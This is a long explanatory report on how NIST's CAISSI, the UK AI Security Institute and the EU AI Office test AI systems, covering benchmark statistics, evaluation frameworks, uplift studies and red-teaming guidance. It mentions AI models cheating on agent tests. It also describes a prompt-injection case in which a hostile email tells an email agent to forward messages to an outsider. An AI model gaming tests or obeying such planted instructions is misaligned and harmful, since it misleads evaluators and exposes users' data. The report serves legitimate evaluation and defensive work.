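# The role of national standards bodies in AI testing, red-teaming and testbeds

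## What standards bodies do and how they differ from regulators

National standards bodies are public or officially recognised organisations that develop measurements, test methods and voluntary standards but do not enforce the law. They have done this for weights, fire doors and encryption for decades, and governments now ask them to do the same for artificial intelligence by devising tests, writing guidance on red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and running shared test environments. The best known, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is part of the Commerce Department. It cannot license an AI product, order a company to change one, or fine anyone. Developers submit models to NIST for testing voluntarily and can decline to do so in future.

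### Four kinds of institution

People use "standards body" loosely for organisations with different jobs. The oldest kind is the national metrology institute, a country's official measurement laboratory. NIST is the American one, according to Standards Portal's *U.S. Standards System*; Britain has the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and France the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE). Much of these laboratories' work is making measurements consistent from one place to another. NIST calibrates other people's instruments and sells reference materials, which are samples with carefully measured properties that other laboratories can use to check their equipment. The equivalent concern in AI is whether two teams that run the same test on the same model will get the same score.

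Formal standards organisations, such as BSI in Britain and AFNOR in France, convene committees of engineers, academics and officials, who argue over a text until they reach consensus. The organisation then publishes it. Each country has one member at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The American member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, rather than NIST, though NIST staff take part in drafting.

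Government AI testing institutes are much newer. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examines the most advanced models and is neither a regulator nor the country's formal standards organisation. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the US government's current term for AI. CAISSI is part of NIST, and the two are easy to confuse because the same agency has both a measurement laboratory and a unit that tests frontier models.

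A regulator has legal power to demand information, restrict products or impose penalties. The most relevant example here is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. These models can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots.

### Testing terms, on the example of an email agent

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as answer questions. A customer gives it access to an inbox, where it reads messages, drafts replies and sends some of them.

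A benchmark for this agent is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It might consist of four hundred invented mailboxes, each with a task, such as finding the unpaid invoice or proposing an hour when everyone is free, and a rule for deciding whether the agent did it. Anyone who runs the benchmark can compare the agent's score with a rival product's. The score measures how often the agent succeeds when nobody is interfering with it. Even then, it needs careful interpretation because models can cheat on agent tests, as the centre's researchers describe in a post listed on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*.

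Red-teamers assume that someone will try to interfere with a system. To test an AI agent that handles a customer's email, a red-teamer might send the customer an ordinary-looking message with a line telling the agent to drop its current task and forward the last twenty messages to a given address. If the agent obeys, an outsider has taken control of it without touching the customer's computer. This is called agent hijacking, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists it among the risks that the centre's agent security team assesses through manual and automated red-teaming. If the first email fails, the tester adapts it to the target and tries again, whereas a benchmark's tasks are fixed.

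Nobody should run these attacks on real email, so the tester needs a testbed, a shared environment of data, software or equipment in which different systems face the same conditions. For the email agent, it might be a simulated office with fictional staff, a payroll folder and a log of everything sent outside the office. The tester can then send the same hostile messages to a second company's agent in the same simulated office.

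NIST groups all this checking under the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). In ordinary engineering usage, testing means running the agent and recording what happens, and evaluation means interpreting the record. Verification checks the agent against its specification, such as a rule that it must ask before sending an attachment outside the company. Validation checks whether the product serves the people who will use it. An agent that asks for permission forty times a day can pass verification but fail validation, because staff will start clicking "yes" without reading.

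An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or a security breach. For example, a real attacker sends an email that leads a company's AI agent to forward the payroll file. If the company's outgoing-mail filter catches the file, the event is a near miss. A tester can produce every other item in this vocabulary on purpose, but incidents happen to customers, and the vendor may be the only party that knows the details. A standards body can ask for those details, but the vendor can decline to provide them.

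### NIST's mandate

NIST describes itself as a "non-regulatory federal agency" with a mission to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Its AI mandate is in a single section of Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted that section in January 2021 and expanded it in 2022.

The statute requires NIST and its director to advance standards and guidelines for AI, support technical standards for trustworthy systems and for tests of bias, and develop a framework for managing AI risks. It allows the director to do more, such as produce datasets or, since 2022, set up testbeds that examine the conditions under which AI systems fail, malfunction or succumb to attack. Companies are treated as collaborators and have no duties. The statute describes the risk framework as voluntary and bars it from requiring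 the use of any particular product. Congress also asked only for guidance on data sharing, to help industry, federal research centres and agencies set up voluntary arrangements.

A 1995 law requires NIST to coordinate federal work on technical standards with the private sector's, but according to Standards Portal, NIST has no control or oversight over other agencies in that work. Its documents gain force when others adopt them, such as purchasing offices, courts or legislatures. Europe has a formal route of this kind in harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the relevant EU law.

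President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST a more definite role in AI red-teaming and test environments. It told NIST to write red-teaming guidelines, to create benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help make testing environments available. These instructions covered NIST's own work and gave it no new authority over anyone's models.

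### What the European Commission can do that NIST cannot

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office require technical documentation, training-data summaries and reports on a model. If this information is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under Article 93, the office can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

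Fines back all three powers. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that a company can be fined wherever it is based if it offers its model in the EU, and that refusing a request for information is enough to draw a fine. If the email agent runs on such a model, the AI Office could require the model's developer to share what it knows about hijacking, have experts attempt it themselves, and require a mitigation. NIST could have experts attempt hijacking only with the developer's consent, and it could only suggest a mitigation.

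| | Standards body: NIST, including CAISSI | Regulator: the Commission's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A US statute that directs NIST to produce guidance and voluntary standards | The EU AI Act, which binds any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Access to models | By agreement with the developer, or by download where the developer has released the model openly | On request, including source code; refusal can bring a fine |
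| Power to demand documents | None | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Consequence of a bad result | None in law; the developer decides what to do | Mandatory mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| What it publishes | Guidance, test methods and some assessments of models | Guidelines for providers; in earlier cases against online platforms, the Commission also published preliminary findings |

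Standards bodies and regulators differ less in practice than their formal roles suggest. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. These dialogues began a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies that signed its voluntary Code of Practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that did not. A regulator with the right to inspect a model also needs people who can test it, and Christoph points out that the unit for the riskiest models is small and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate them. One report he cites recommends at least 160 staff by 2030.

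The AI Office's reach is also limited. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that several bodies share enforcement of the Act, with the AI Office handling general-purpose models directly. Amendments have also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Still, a provider in friendly dialogue with the AI Office knows that enforcement can follow if the dialogue fails. A company talking to NIST has nothing comparable to fear, which may make it more candid or less attentive.

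### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American testing centre has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the same week as Biden's executive order on AI. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the tasks of helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and address known harms. In May 2024, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* added a plan for the institute to test advanced models itself. The vision's two principles were that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

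Under President Trump, the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had no power to limit them. The department gave CAISI six tasks. They still include voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards and model testing, but not content authentication. They also replace the word "safety" with security and "demonstrable risks", with cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. CAISI gained work that its predecessor's founding announcement had not mentioned: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and representing US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary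 regulation" by foreign governments. That last task fits poorly with measurement, because readers trust a laboratory's findings more when they believe it has no stake in the result, and CAISI has instructions to take a side in arguments about regulation abroad.

The third name came from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which includes simple prediction software. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Statutes keep the old word,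 and the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. In NIST documents, "SI systems" means AI systems, and the NIST topic page now headed *Super intelligence* (2017) lists the AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and slightly shorter wording about which NIST staff will help. Although the mission has barely changed, control of the centre may have shifted. Officially CAISSI is a research unit that reports to the NIST director. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to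 work under the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of these accounts rely on unnamed sources. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the Associated Press story, critics of the move fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

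The centre could use more funding. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is filling in. At the end of September, none of the six teams on its careers page was hiring.

The evidence of political direction is firmer in what the centre publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. NIST has continued to issue guidance. In early December it listed new practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until February 2027.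 The pause seems to apply to results about particular models, which are the findings a company would most notice.

### What the evidence has to settle

A standards body without enforcement power can test open-weight models, which anyone can download, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to test closed products. CAISI needed no agreement to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 because the model is open-weight. With a closed product such as an email agent, the body sees only the version the vendor chooses to submit, for as long as the vendor allows. It can discover in a testbed that a hidden instruction hijacks the agent, but it cannot demand the vendor's own red-team results or the logs that would show whether this has already happened to a customer.

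It is harder to judge what a standards body can get others to do. A published test result shows only that someone ran a test. Evidence of influence would be a repaired product, a changed contract, or an incident that a company reported voluntarily. Even a repair is not conclusive, because the companies that volunteer for testing may be the ones that would have found and fixed the fault anyway.

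## How test methods are developed

In 2026 NIST published four documents on testing AI systems, which an evaluator could apply in turn to a single product. NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing, running and reporting an automated benchmark, and NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of the resulting score. NIST AI 200-2 describes a method for combining several kinds of test into an assessment for a particular organisation. NIST SP 2400-801 covers uplift, which is how much AI improves what people can do. All four are voluntary, and all but NIST AI 800-3 are still drafts.

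Evaluators need help developing tests. Audits of widely used tests for AI agents often find the same faults, according to *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026). The program that checks the answers may be brittle or incomplete. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may be able to exploit the software that runs the test. Some benchmarks also lack statistical tests, so a buyer cannot tell whether a difference between two products is real or due to chance.

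### From objective to report

CAISI released the draft of 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff who evaluate AI systems at organisations that build them, use them or test them for others. The practices come from CAISI's work with leading American developers and from measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

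The draft deals only with automated benchmarks, in which software scores the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarises CAISI's advice that these work best on structured, checkable tasks that stay the same over time, and less well where judgement is subjective or a person takes part. Software can easily check whether the email agent found the unpaid invoice, but it is much worse at checking whether a reply to an angry client was tactful.

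An evaluator starts by writing down what the results are for and what capability, called the construct, the test should measure. "Good at email" is too vague to test, but "finds the unpaid invoice in an English-language mailbox of up to 500 messages" is measurable and shows what the test leaves out, such as other languages. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testers that builds on NIST's draft, gives more detailed advice on this step. If a construct has several parts, the evaluator should measure them separately. An agent that cannot open a scanned invoice and one that misunderstands the request will both fail the task, but the vendor would have to fix different things.

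Evaluators next choose a benchmark. CAISI wants them to document what each candidate measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or is only a proxy for it. A benchmark also needs to be difficult enough to distinguish between products. One on which every product scores 98% no longer does, and is called saturated. Contamination is another concern, because a model trained on the questions can score higher than it would on unseen ones. Keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk.

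The evaluator then designs the protocol, the procedures for putting questions to the system and scoring its responses. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four principles for protocol design: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. External validity means that test conditions should resemble real use. Cost control is included because long runs are expensive, and letting a model reason for longer usually raises both its score and the cost.

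Comparing models consistently can conflict with getting the best performance from each one. If two agents get identical instructions, the wording may happen to suit one of them better, which would make the comparison less fair. NAAIMES says evaluators should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but how far they standardise the instructions should depend on the test's purpose. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do should adjust the prompt for each model until it performs well.

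An evaluator who rewrites a prompt twenty times and keeps the version with the highest score has partly fitted the prompt to those particular questions. To avoid this, the evaluator can divide the questions beforehand, using perhaps two to five for first experiments and about 70 to 80 percent for tuning. The system is then scored on the remaining 20 to 30 percent, which the evaluator has not looked at. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a smaller share can be enough for tuning when the benchmark is very large.

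Several settings can change a model's score without being visible in it. Internet access lets a model look up the answers, and agents have found other ways to cheat. The choice of hosting company also matters, because two hosts can serve nominally the same model with different capabilities, for instance if one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The evaluator should record the model version, host, reasoning setting and code version, and keep full logs of each run. A small trial run, checked against the developer's published scores, can catch a badly configured model before the full test uses up the budget.

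When no program can check an answer, evaluators often have a second language model grade it. People should check a sample of those grades. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different neighbourhoods by race. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that staff who went through the raw data found invented facts and broken prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The group also warned that the company behind a grading model can retire it, which prevents anyone from repeating the test later.

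In the last part of the draft, on reporting, CAISI recommends that evaluators state their uncertainty as standard errors or confidence intervals, consider publishing results for each question, and claim no more than the test supports. It also lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. A vendor following this advice would report that its agent completed 75% of attempts on 200 invented English-language tasks, with five attempts at each, and give the margin of error and the settings, rather than advertise that the agent "handles 75% of office email".

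NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of 800-2. In July 2026 the international network was still citing the January draft. Evaluators can use a draft, and the network evidently has, but a buyer who cites it in a contract is relying on a text that NIST may still change.

### How far to trust a score

A benchmark score is uncertain for two reasons. A language model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so a second run of the test would give a slightly different score. The questions are also only a sample of those the benchmark's designers could have written, and a different sample might have been a little easier or harder.

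Whether the choice of questions matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. A developer checking whether an update made its agent worse can rerun the same questions, so it needs only benchmark accuracy. A customer needs generalized accuracy because it will never send the agent the 200 mailboxes invented for the test.

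Standard sampling theory gives a variance for each. Let n be the number of questions and k the number of tries at each. Every question has some true rate at which the model gets it right, p. Two more quantities describe the spread of the results:

- W, the variation within questions, is the average of p × (1 − p) over all the questions. It is zero if the model always does the same thing on the same question.
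- B, the variation between questions, is the variance of p from one question to another. It is zero if all the questions are equally hard for the model.

The formulas are then:

Variance for benchmark accuracy = W / (n × k)

Variance for generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (n × k)

The only difference is the term B / n, which accounts for chance in which questions the designers chose. In both cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

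An invented benchmark has 200 questions, and a model tries each one five times. Its chance of answering correctly is 95% on half the questions and 55% on the other half, so its mean accuracy is 75%. W is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.1475. The accuracy on each half is 0.20 from the mean, so B is 0.20 squared, or 0.04.

For benchmark accuracy, the variance is 0.1475 / 1,000 = 0.0001475. Its square root is about 0.0121, and the margin is about 2.4 percentage points. For generalized accuracy, the variance is 0.04 / 200 + 0.0001475 = 0.0003475. The square root is about 0.0186 and the margin about 3.7 points. The evaluator can therefore report 75% plus or minus 2.4 points on these questions, or 75% plus or minus 3.7 points on questions like them. (A real evaluator does not know the true rates and has to estimate W and B from the answers, which takes at least two tries per question.)

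The formulas also help with planning. Repeating the same 200 questions would shrink the first margin toward zero, but the second would never fall below 2.8 points, because extra tries don't reduce B / n. If the evaluator could collect another 1,000 answers, raising the number of tries to ten per question would bring the margin for generalized accuracy down to 3.2 points, while adding 200 new questions would bring it down to 2.6. Setting questions aside for tuning widens the margin. If the evaluator had used 150 of the 200 questions to adjust the prompt and scored the model only on the other 50, the margin would have been 7.3 points.

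Suppose a rival model scores 79% with a similar pattern of answers. On these 200 questions, the margin for the difference between the two models is about 3.4 points, so the rival is ahead. For questions in general, the margin is about 5.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question would usually narrow this second margin, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. NIST's *New Report* notes that some pairs of real models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

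Keller and colleagues recommend considering a further method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Other fields have used GLMMs for a long time, and examination boards use close relatives of them to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the paper. In its simplest form, a GLMM gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and subtracts one from the other:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

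The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, while the corresponding probability p stays between 0 and 1. "Generalized" refers to this conversion, and "linear" refers to the subtraction on the right. "Mixed" means that the method estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed number but treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually one shaped like a bell curve. Once the evaluator has fitted the curve to the answers, generalized accuracy is the average probability of a correct answer over the whole curve.

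Assuming that question difficulties follow a single bell curve makes the estimates more precise, provided that the assumption is roughly true. It would not hold for the invented benchmark, whose questions form two clumps, with log-odds of about 2.9 and 0.2. An evaluator who plotted the estimated difficulties would probably notice the clumps. A GLMM makes more assumptions than simple averaging but also offers some ways of checking them, which NIST counts as an advantage.

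Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar scores for each model but different margins of error. The usual shortcut divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this made the margins much too wide because it includes variation from sampling questions, even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the shortcut was valid but imprecise. Averaging several tries per question narrowed the margins, and the GLMM narrowed them further.

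Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had higher estimated difficulty for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Either different questions are difficult for people and models, or the labels are wrong even for people.

A set of the models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about judging whether an argument is logically valid. The average alone doesn't show that results on the table task varied less between tries at the same problem, and more from one problem to another, than results on the logic task.

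None of these methods can correct for a badly chosen benchmark. Generalized accuracy means accuracy on questions like those in the test, and it is calculated as if the test questions were a fair sample of that larger set, even though designers usually pick them by hand. If the 200 invented mailboxes are tidier than real ones, the agent will do worse at work than its score suggests, and the margin of 3.7 points does not account for the difference.

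### The reliability criticism

Researchers at Princeton University praised the structure of 800-2 in their comment to NIST but argued that it measures too little. The draft concentrates on capability, or what a system can do, and their complaint is that a customer also needs to know whether it will do the same thing tomorrow. They divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
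- Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, such as a rephrased request or a failed connection.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, in their sense, is how much damage its failures do.

The invented benchmark shows why consistency needs separate attention. Three agents all score 75% on its 200 questions, with five tries at each question. The second agent is the one in the worked example.

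| Pattern of answers | Margin on these questions | Margin on questions like them | Questions it would get right five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 150 questions, always wrong on 50 | 0 points | 6.0 points | 75% |
| Right 95% of the time on half, 55% on the other half | 2.4 points | 3.7 points | 41% |
| Right 75% of the time on every question | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 24% |

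A company could use the agent in the first row by finding out which tasks the agent cannot do and giving those to a person. The company would have to check everything the agent in the third row did. Yet the third agent has the narrowest margin for generalized accuracy, so an evaluator who reported only the mean and the margin would make the least dependable agent look like the one measured most precisely.

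The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times and measuring reliability in twelve ways. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but their combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not tell which tasks they would complete correctly.

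They also found that errors in the answer key distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. If an agent is confident in a correct answer but is marked wrong because the key is faulty, it looks overconfident. When the researchers removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

The researchers call their findings preliminary and say they used a limited set of benchmarks. The newest models in the study are also about a year old, so the lag it found may have changed since. The argument about method does not depend on whether it has. NIST could answer that 800-2 covers one kind of evaluation and that CAISI expects to write guidelines for others. But the researchers point out that NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthiness. Their study measured reliability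 with automated benchmarks, which 800-2 does cover.

The researchers propose fairly modest changes. The draft already discusses repeated tries, but treats them as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The researchers would make repetition a basic requirement, add reworded prompts and deliberate faults, have evaluators record how confident the agent was, and report the worst outcomes next to the average. Repetition multiplies the cost of a test, which is a real objection for a small evaluator. 800-3 already supplies part of the analysis, since separating W from B shows whether failures are consistent or erratic. It does not cover how severe the failures are, so an agent that formats a date wrongly loses one mark, the same as an agent that sends the payroll file to a stranger.

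### Fitting the tests to one organisation

An organisation usually has several questions about an AI system, and even a well-measured benchmark score addresses only one of them. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for this problem, called TEVV-Athlon. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the method as intended for anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. An organisation uses it to build a custom assessment, in which Events and Tools test the system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The comment period closed on 6 October.

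*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. An accounting firm thinking of buying the email agent might go through them like this.

In the first stage, "articulate and organize," the firm states that it wants clerks to spend less time chasing unpaid invoices and no client's papers to reach an outsider. It also decides who will run the assessment and who will act on the results.

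In the second stage, define and construct, the firm turns these wishes into something measurable. Under the concept "keeps client papers confidential", it might place two Blocks: how often the agent picks the wrong recipient, and how often a hostile email hijacks it. Under "saves time", it might place a Block for the minutes a clerk spends on each invoice. The firm then chooses Events to produce the data, such as a benchmark run, a day of red-teaming and a two-week trial with six clerks. The Tools could include a scoring program, a log of outgoing mail and a questionnaire.

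The firm holds the Events in the third stage, "apply and measure". One Event can supply data on several Blocks. For example, the two-week trial would show how many minutes the clerks saved, and the mail log from those two weeks would show whether anything went to the wrong address.

In the last stage, synthesize and interrogate, the firm combines the results and asks what conclusions they support. For example, the agent might never have picked a wrong recipient on the benchmark but done so twice in the trial, where two clients had similar names. Averaging the results of both Events would hide those two errors, the finding that matters most to the firm.

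According to Marks, NIST's draft explains the need for several kinds of evidence by citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who tunes an agent to one benchmark may raise its score without improving its work. Running realistic trials alongside benchmarks makes this harder to do and easier to notice.

If every firm builds its own TEVV-Athlon, however, two firms that assess the same agent may measure different things and have no way to compare results. National measurement laboratories exist largely to prevent that. Marks, a risk consultant, thinks the framework's flexibility is part of its value and warns compliance departments against standardising it away. NIST seems to address comparability and flexibility in separate drafts, with 800-2 aiming for scores that others can reproduce and 200-2 for answers that suit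 one user. A buyer given a vendor's TEVV-Athlon would still have to check whose objectives it was designed to serve.

### Measuring uplift

An uplift study tests people, some with AI and some without, rather than the AI system itself. NAAIMES describes the purpose as finding out whether AI meaningfully improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with the status quo, such as an internet search. This matters for both productivity and dangerous tasks. A model may answer difficult biology questions correctly but add little to what a determined amateur could find online, or answer imperfectly but help the amateur past the one step that would have stopped them.

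CAISSI opened its draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November 2026. Like 800-2, it is an initial public draft, so the text is likely to change.

The usual design resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and internet access, but only one may use the AI model. Graders then mark the results without knowing which group each person was in. Random assignment matters because keen or skilled people would otherwise tend to choose the AI group, and their skill would look like uplift.

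People vary much more than repeated runs of a model do, and they cost more, so these trials tend to be small. Suppose there are 50 people in each group. With AI, 25 of them (50%) complete the task. Without it, 15 (30%) do. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, and its variance is the sum of the two groups' variances:

0.50 × 0.50 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50 = 0.0092

The square root is about 0.096, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 19 points. The true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point, which would make the AI almost useless, to 39 points, which would more than double the success rate. If one fewer person in the AI group had succeeded, the difference would have been 18 points with the same margin, and the researchers could not have ruled out zero uplift.

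Small trials also miss real effects. If the true success rates were 50% and 30%, a trial of this size would fail to find a statistically significant difference about 45% of the time. If they were 40% and 30%, it would fail more than 80% of the time. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 177 people per group, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 700 per group, or 1,400 in total. Few laboratories can recruit that many suitable volunteers for a long practical task, especially one that requires specialist skills.

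Misreading a small trial is most dangerous when the trial finds little uplift. Suppose 18 of the 50 people with AI succeed, compared with the same 15 of the 50 without it. The estimated uplift is 6 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, so a developer might announce that its model gives no meaningful help. But the margin of error is about 18 points, so the data are also compatible with an uplift of 24. A finding of "no significant uplift" is reassuring only if the upper end of the interval is also low.

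The comparison also depends on what the group without AI can use. Ordinary search engines now include AI answers, so that group may get some of the help the study is trying to measure. A large trial can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

### Pass marks and acceptable risk

An evaluator who has followed this advice has a score, a realistic margin of error, some idea of how the system fails, and perhaps an estimate of uplift. NIST largely leaves users to decide whether those results are good enough. The TEVV-Athlon draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. A score of 75% plus or minus 3.7 points would be enough for a firm that needs 70% but not for one that needs 80%, and statistics can't determine which threshold is right.

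The same test result can be acceptable for one use and too risky for another. Researchers at Princeton University give the example of an agent that is right 90% of the time, which may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to work alone. They also point to aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how bad a failure would be. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft that misses its target. NIST could publish similar targets for AI agents, but it could not require anyone to use them, and it would be taking a position on how much risk the public should bear.

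NFHA and 17 other organisations asked NIST for stricter evaluation of AI systems used in fields such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice, including tests for discrimination and monitoring after release. They also asked for advice on what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. They think the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when someone chooses what to measure.

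Whoever runs the evaluation makes that choice, and this may be the vendor. A vendor could define its objective as finding unpaid invoices, test that carefully and report the margin of error correctly. It would have followed most of NIST's advice on benchmarks without ever checking whether a hostile email can hijack the agent. A customer could require the missing test and write a pass mark into the contract, and a regulator could demand evidence of both. NIST can give them a sound method to refer to, but someone else has to decide how many failures, such as leaked payroll files, are acceptable. NIST also prepares zero drafts, which are early texts that private standards organisations can develop into formal standards.

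## Red-teaming guidance and exercises

A benchmark's fixed tasks can't measure how well the email agent resists an attacker who adapts. It takes red-teamers to test this, and in October 2023 President Biden told NIST to write guidelines for them.

### What became of the 2023 assignment

Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with the developer. This definition is broader than the usual one in computer security because the flaws could include discriminatory or unexpected behaviour as well as security holes. The order gave NIST 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines, mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten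 security or public health.

NIST's guidelines were voluntary, but under another clause, developers of these models would have had to tell the federal government how the models performed in red-team tests based on the guidelines, and what they had done about the results. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to report any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, such as biological weapons and self-replication.

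NIST released the final version of its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Executive Order 14110. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes the profile as a list of 12 risks and just over 200 actions for managing them. Its advice on red-teaming takes up about a page of an appendix and includes little on how to run an exercise. The appendix groups exercises by who carries out the attacks: members of the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with an AI model. Public exercises can work better with large groups. Using AI attackers can cost less than using people alone, and they may be better at finding some kinds of harm.

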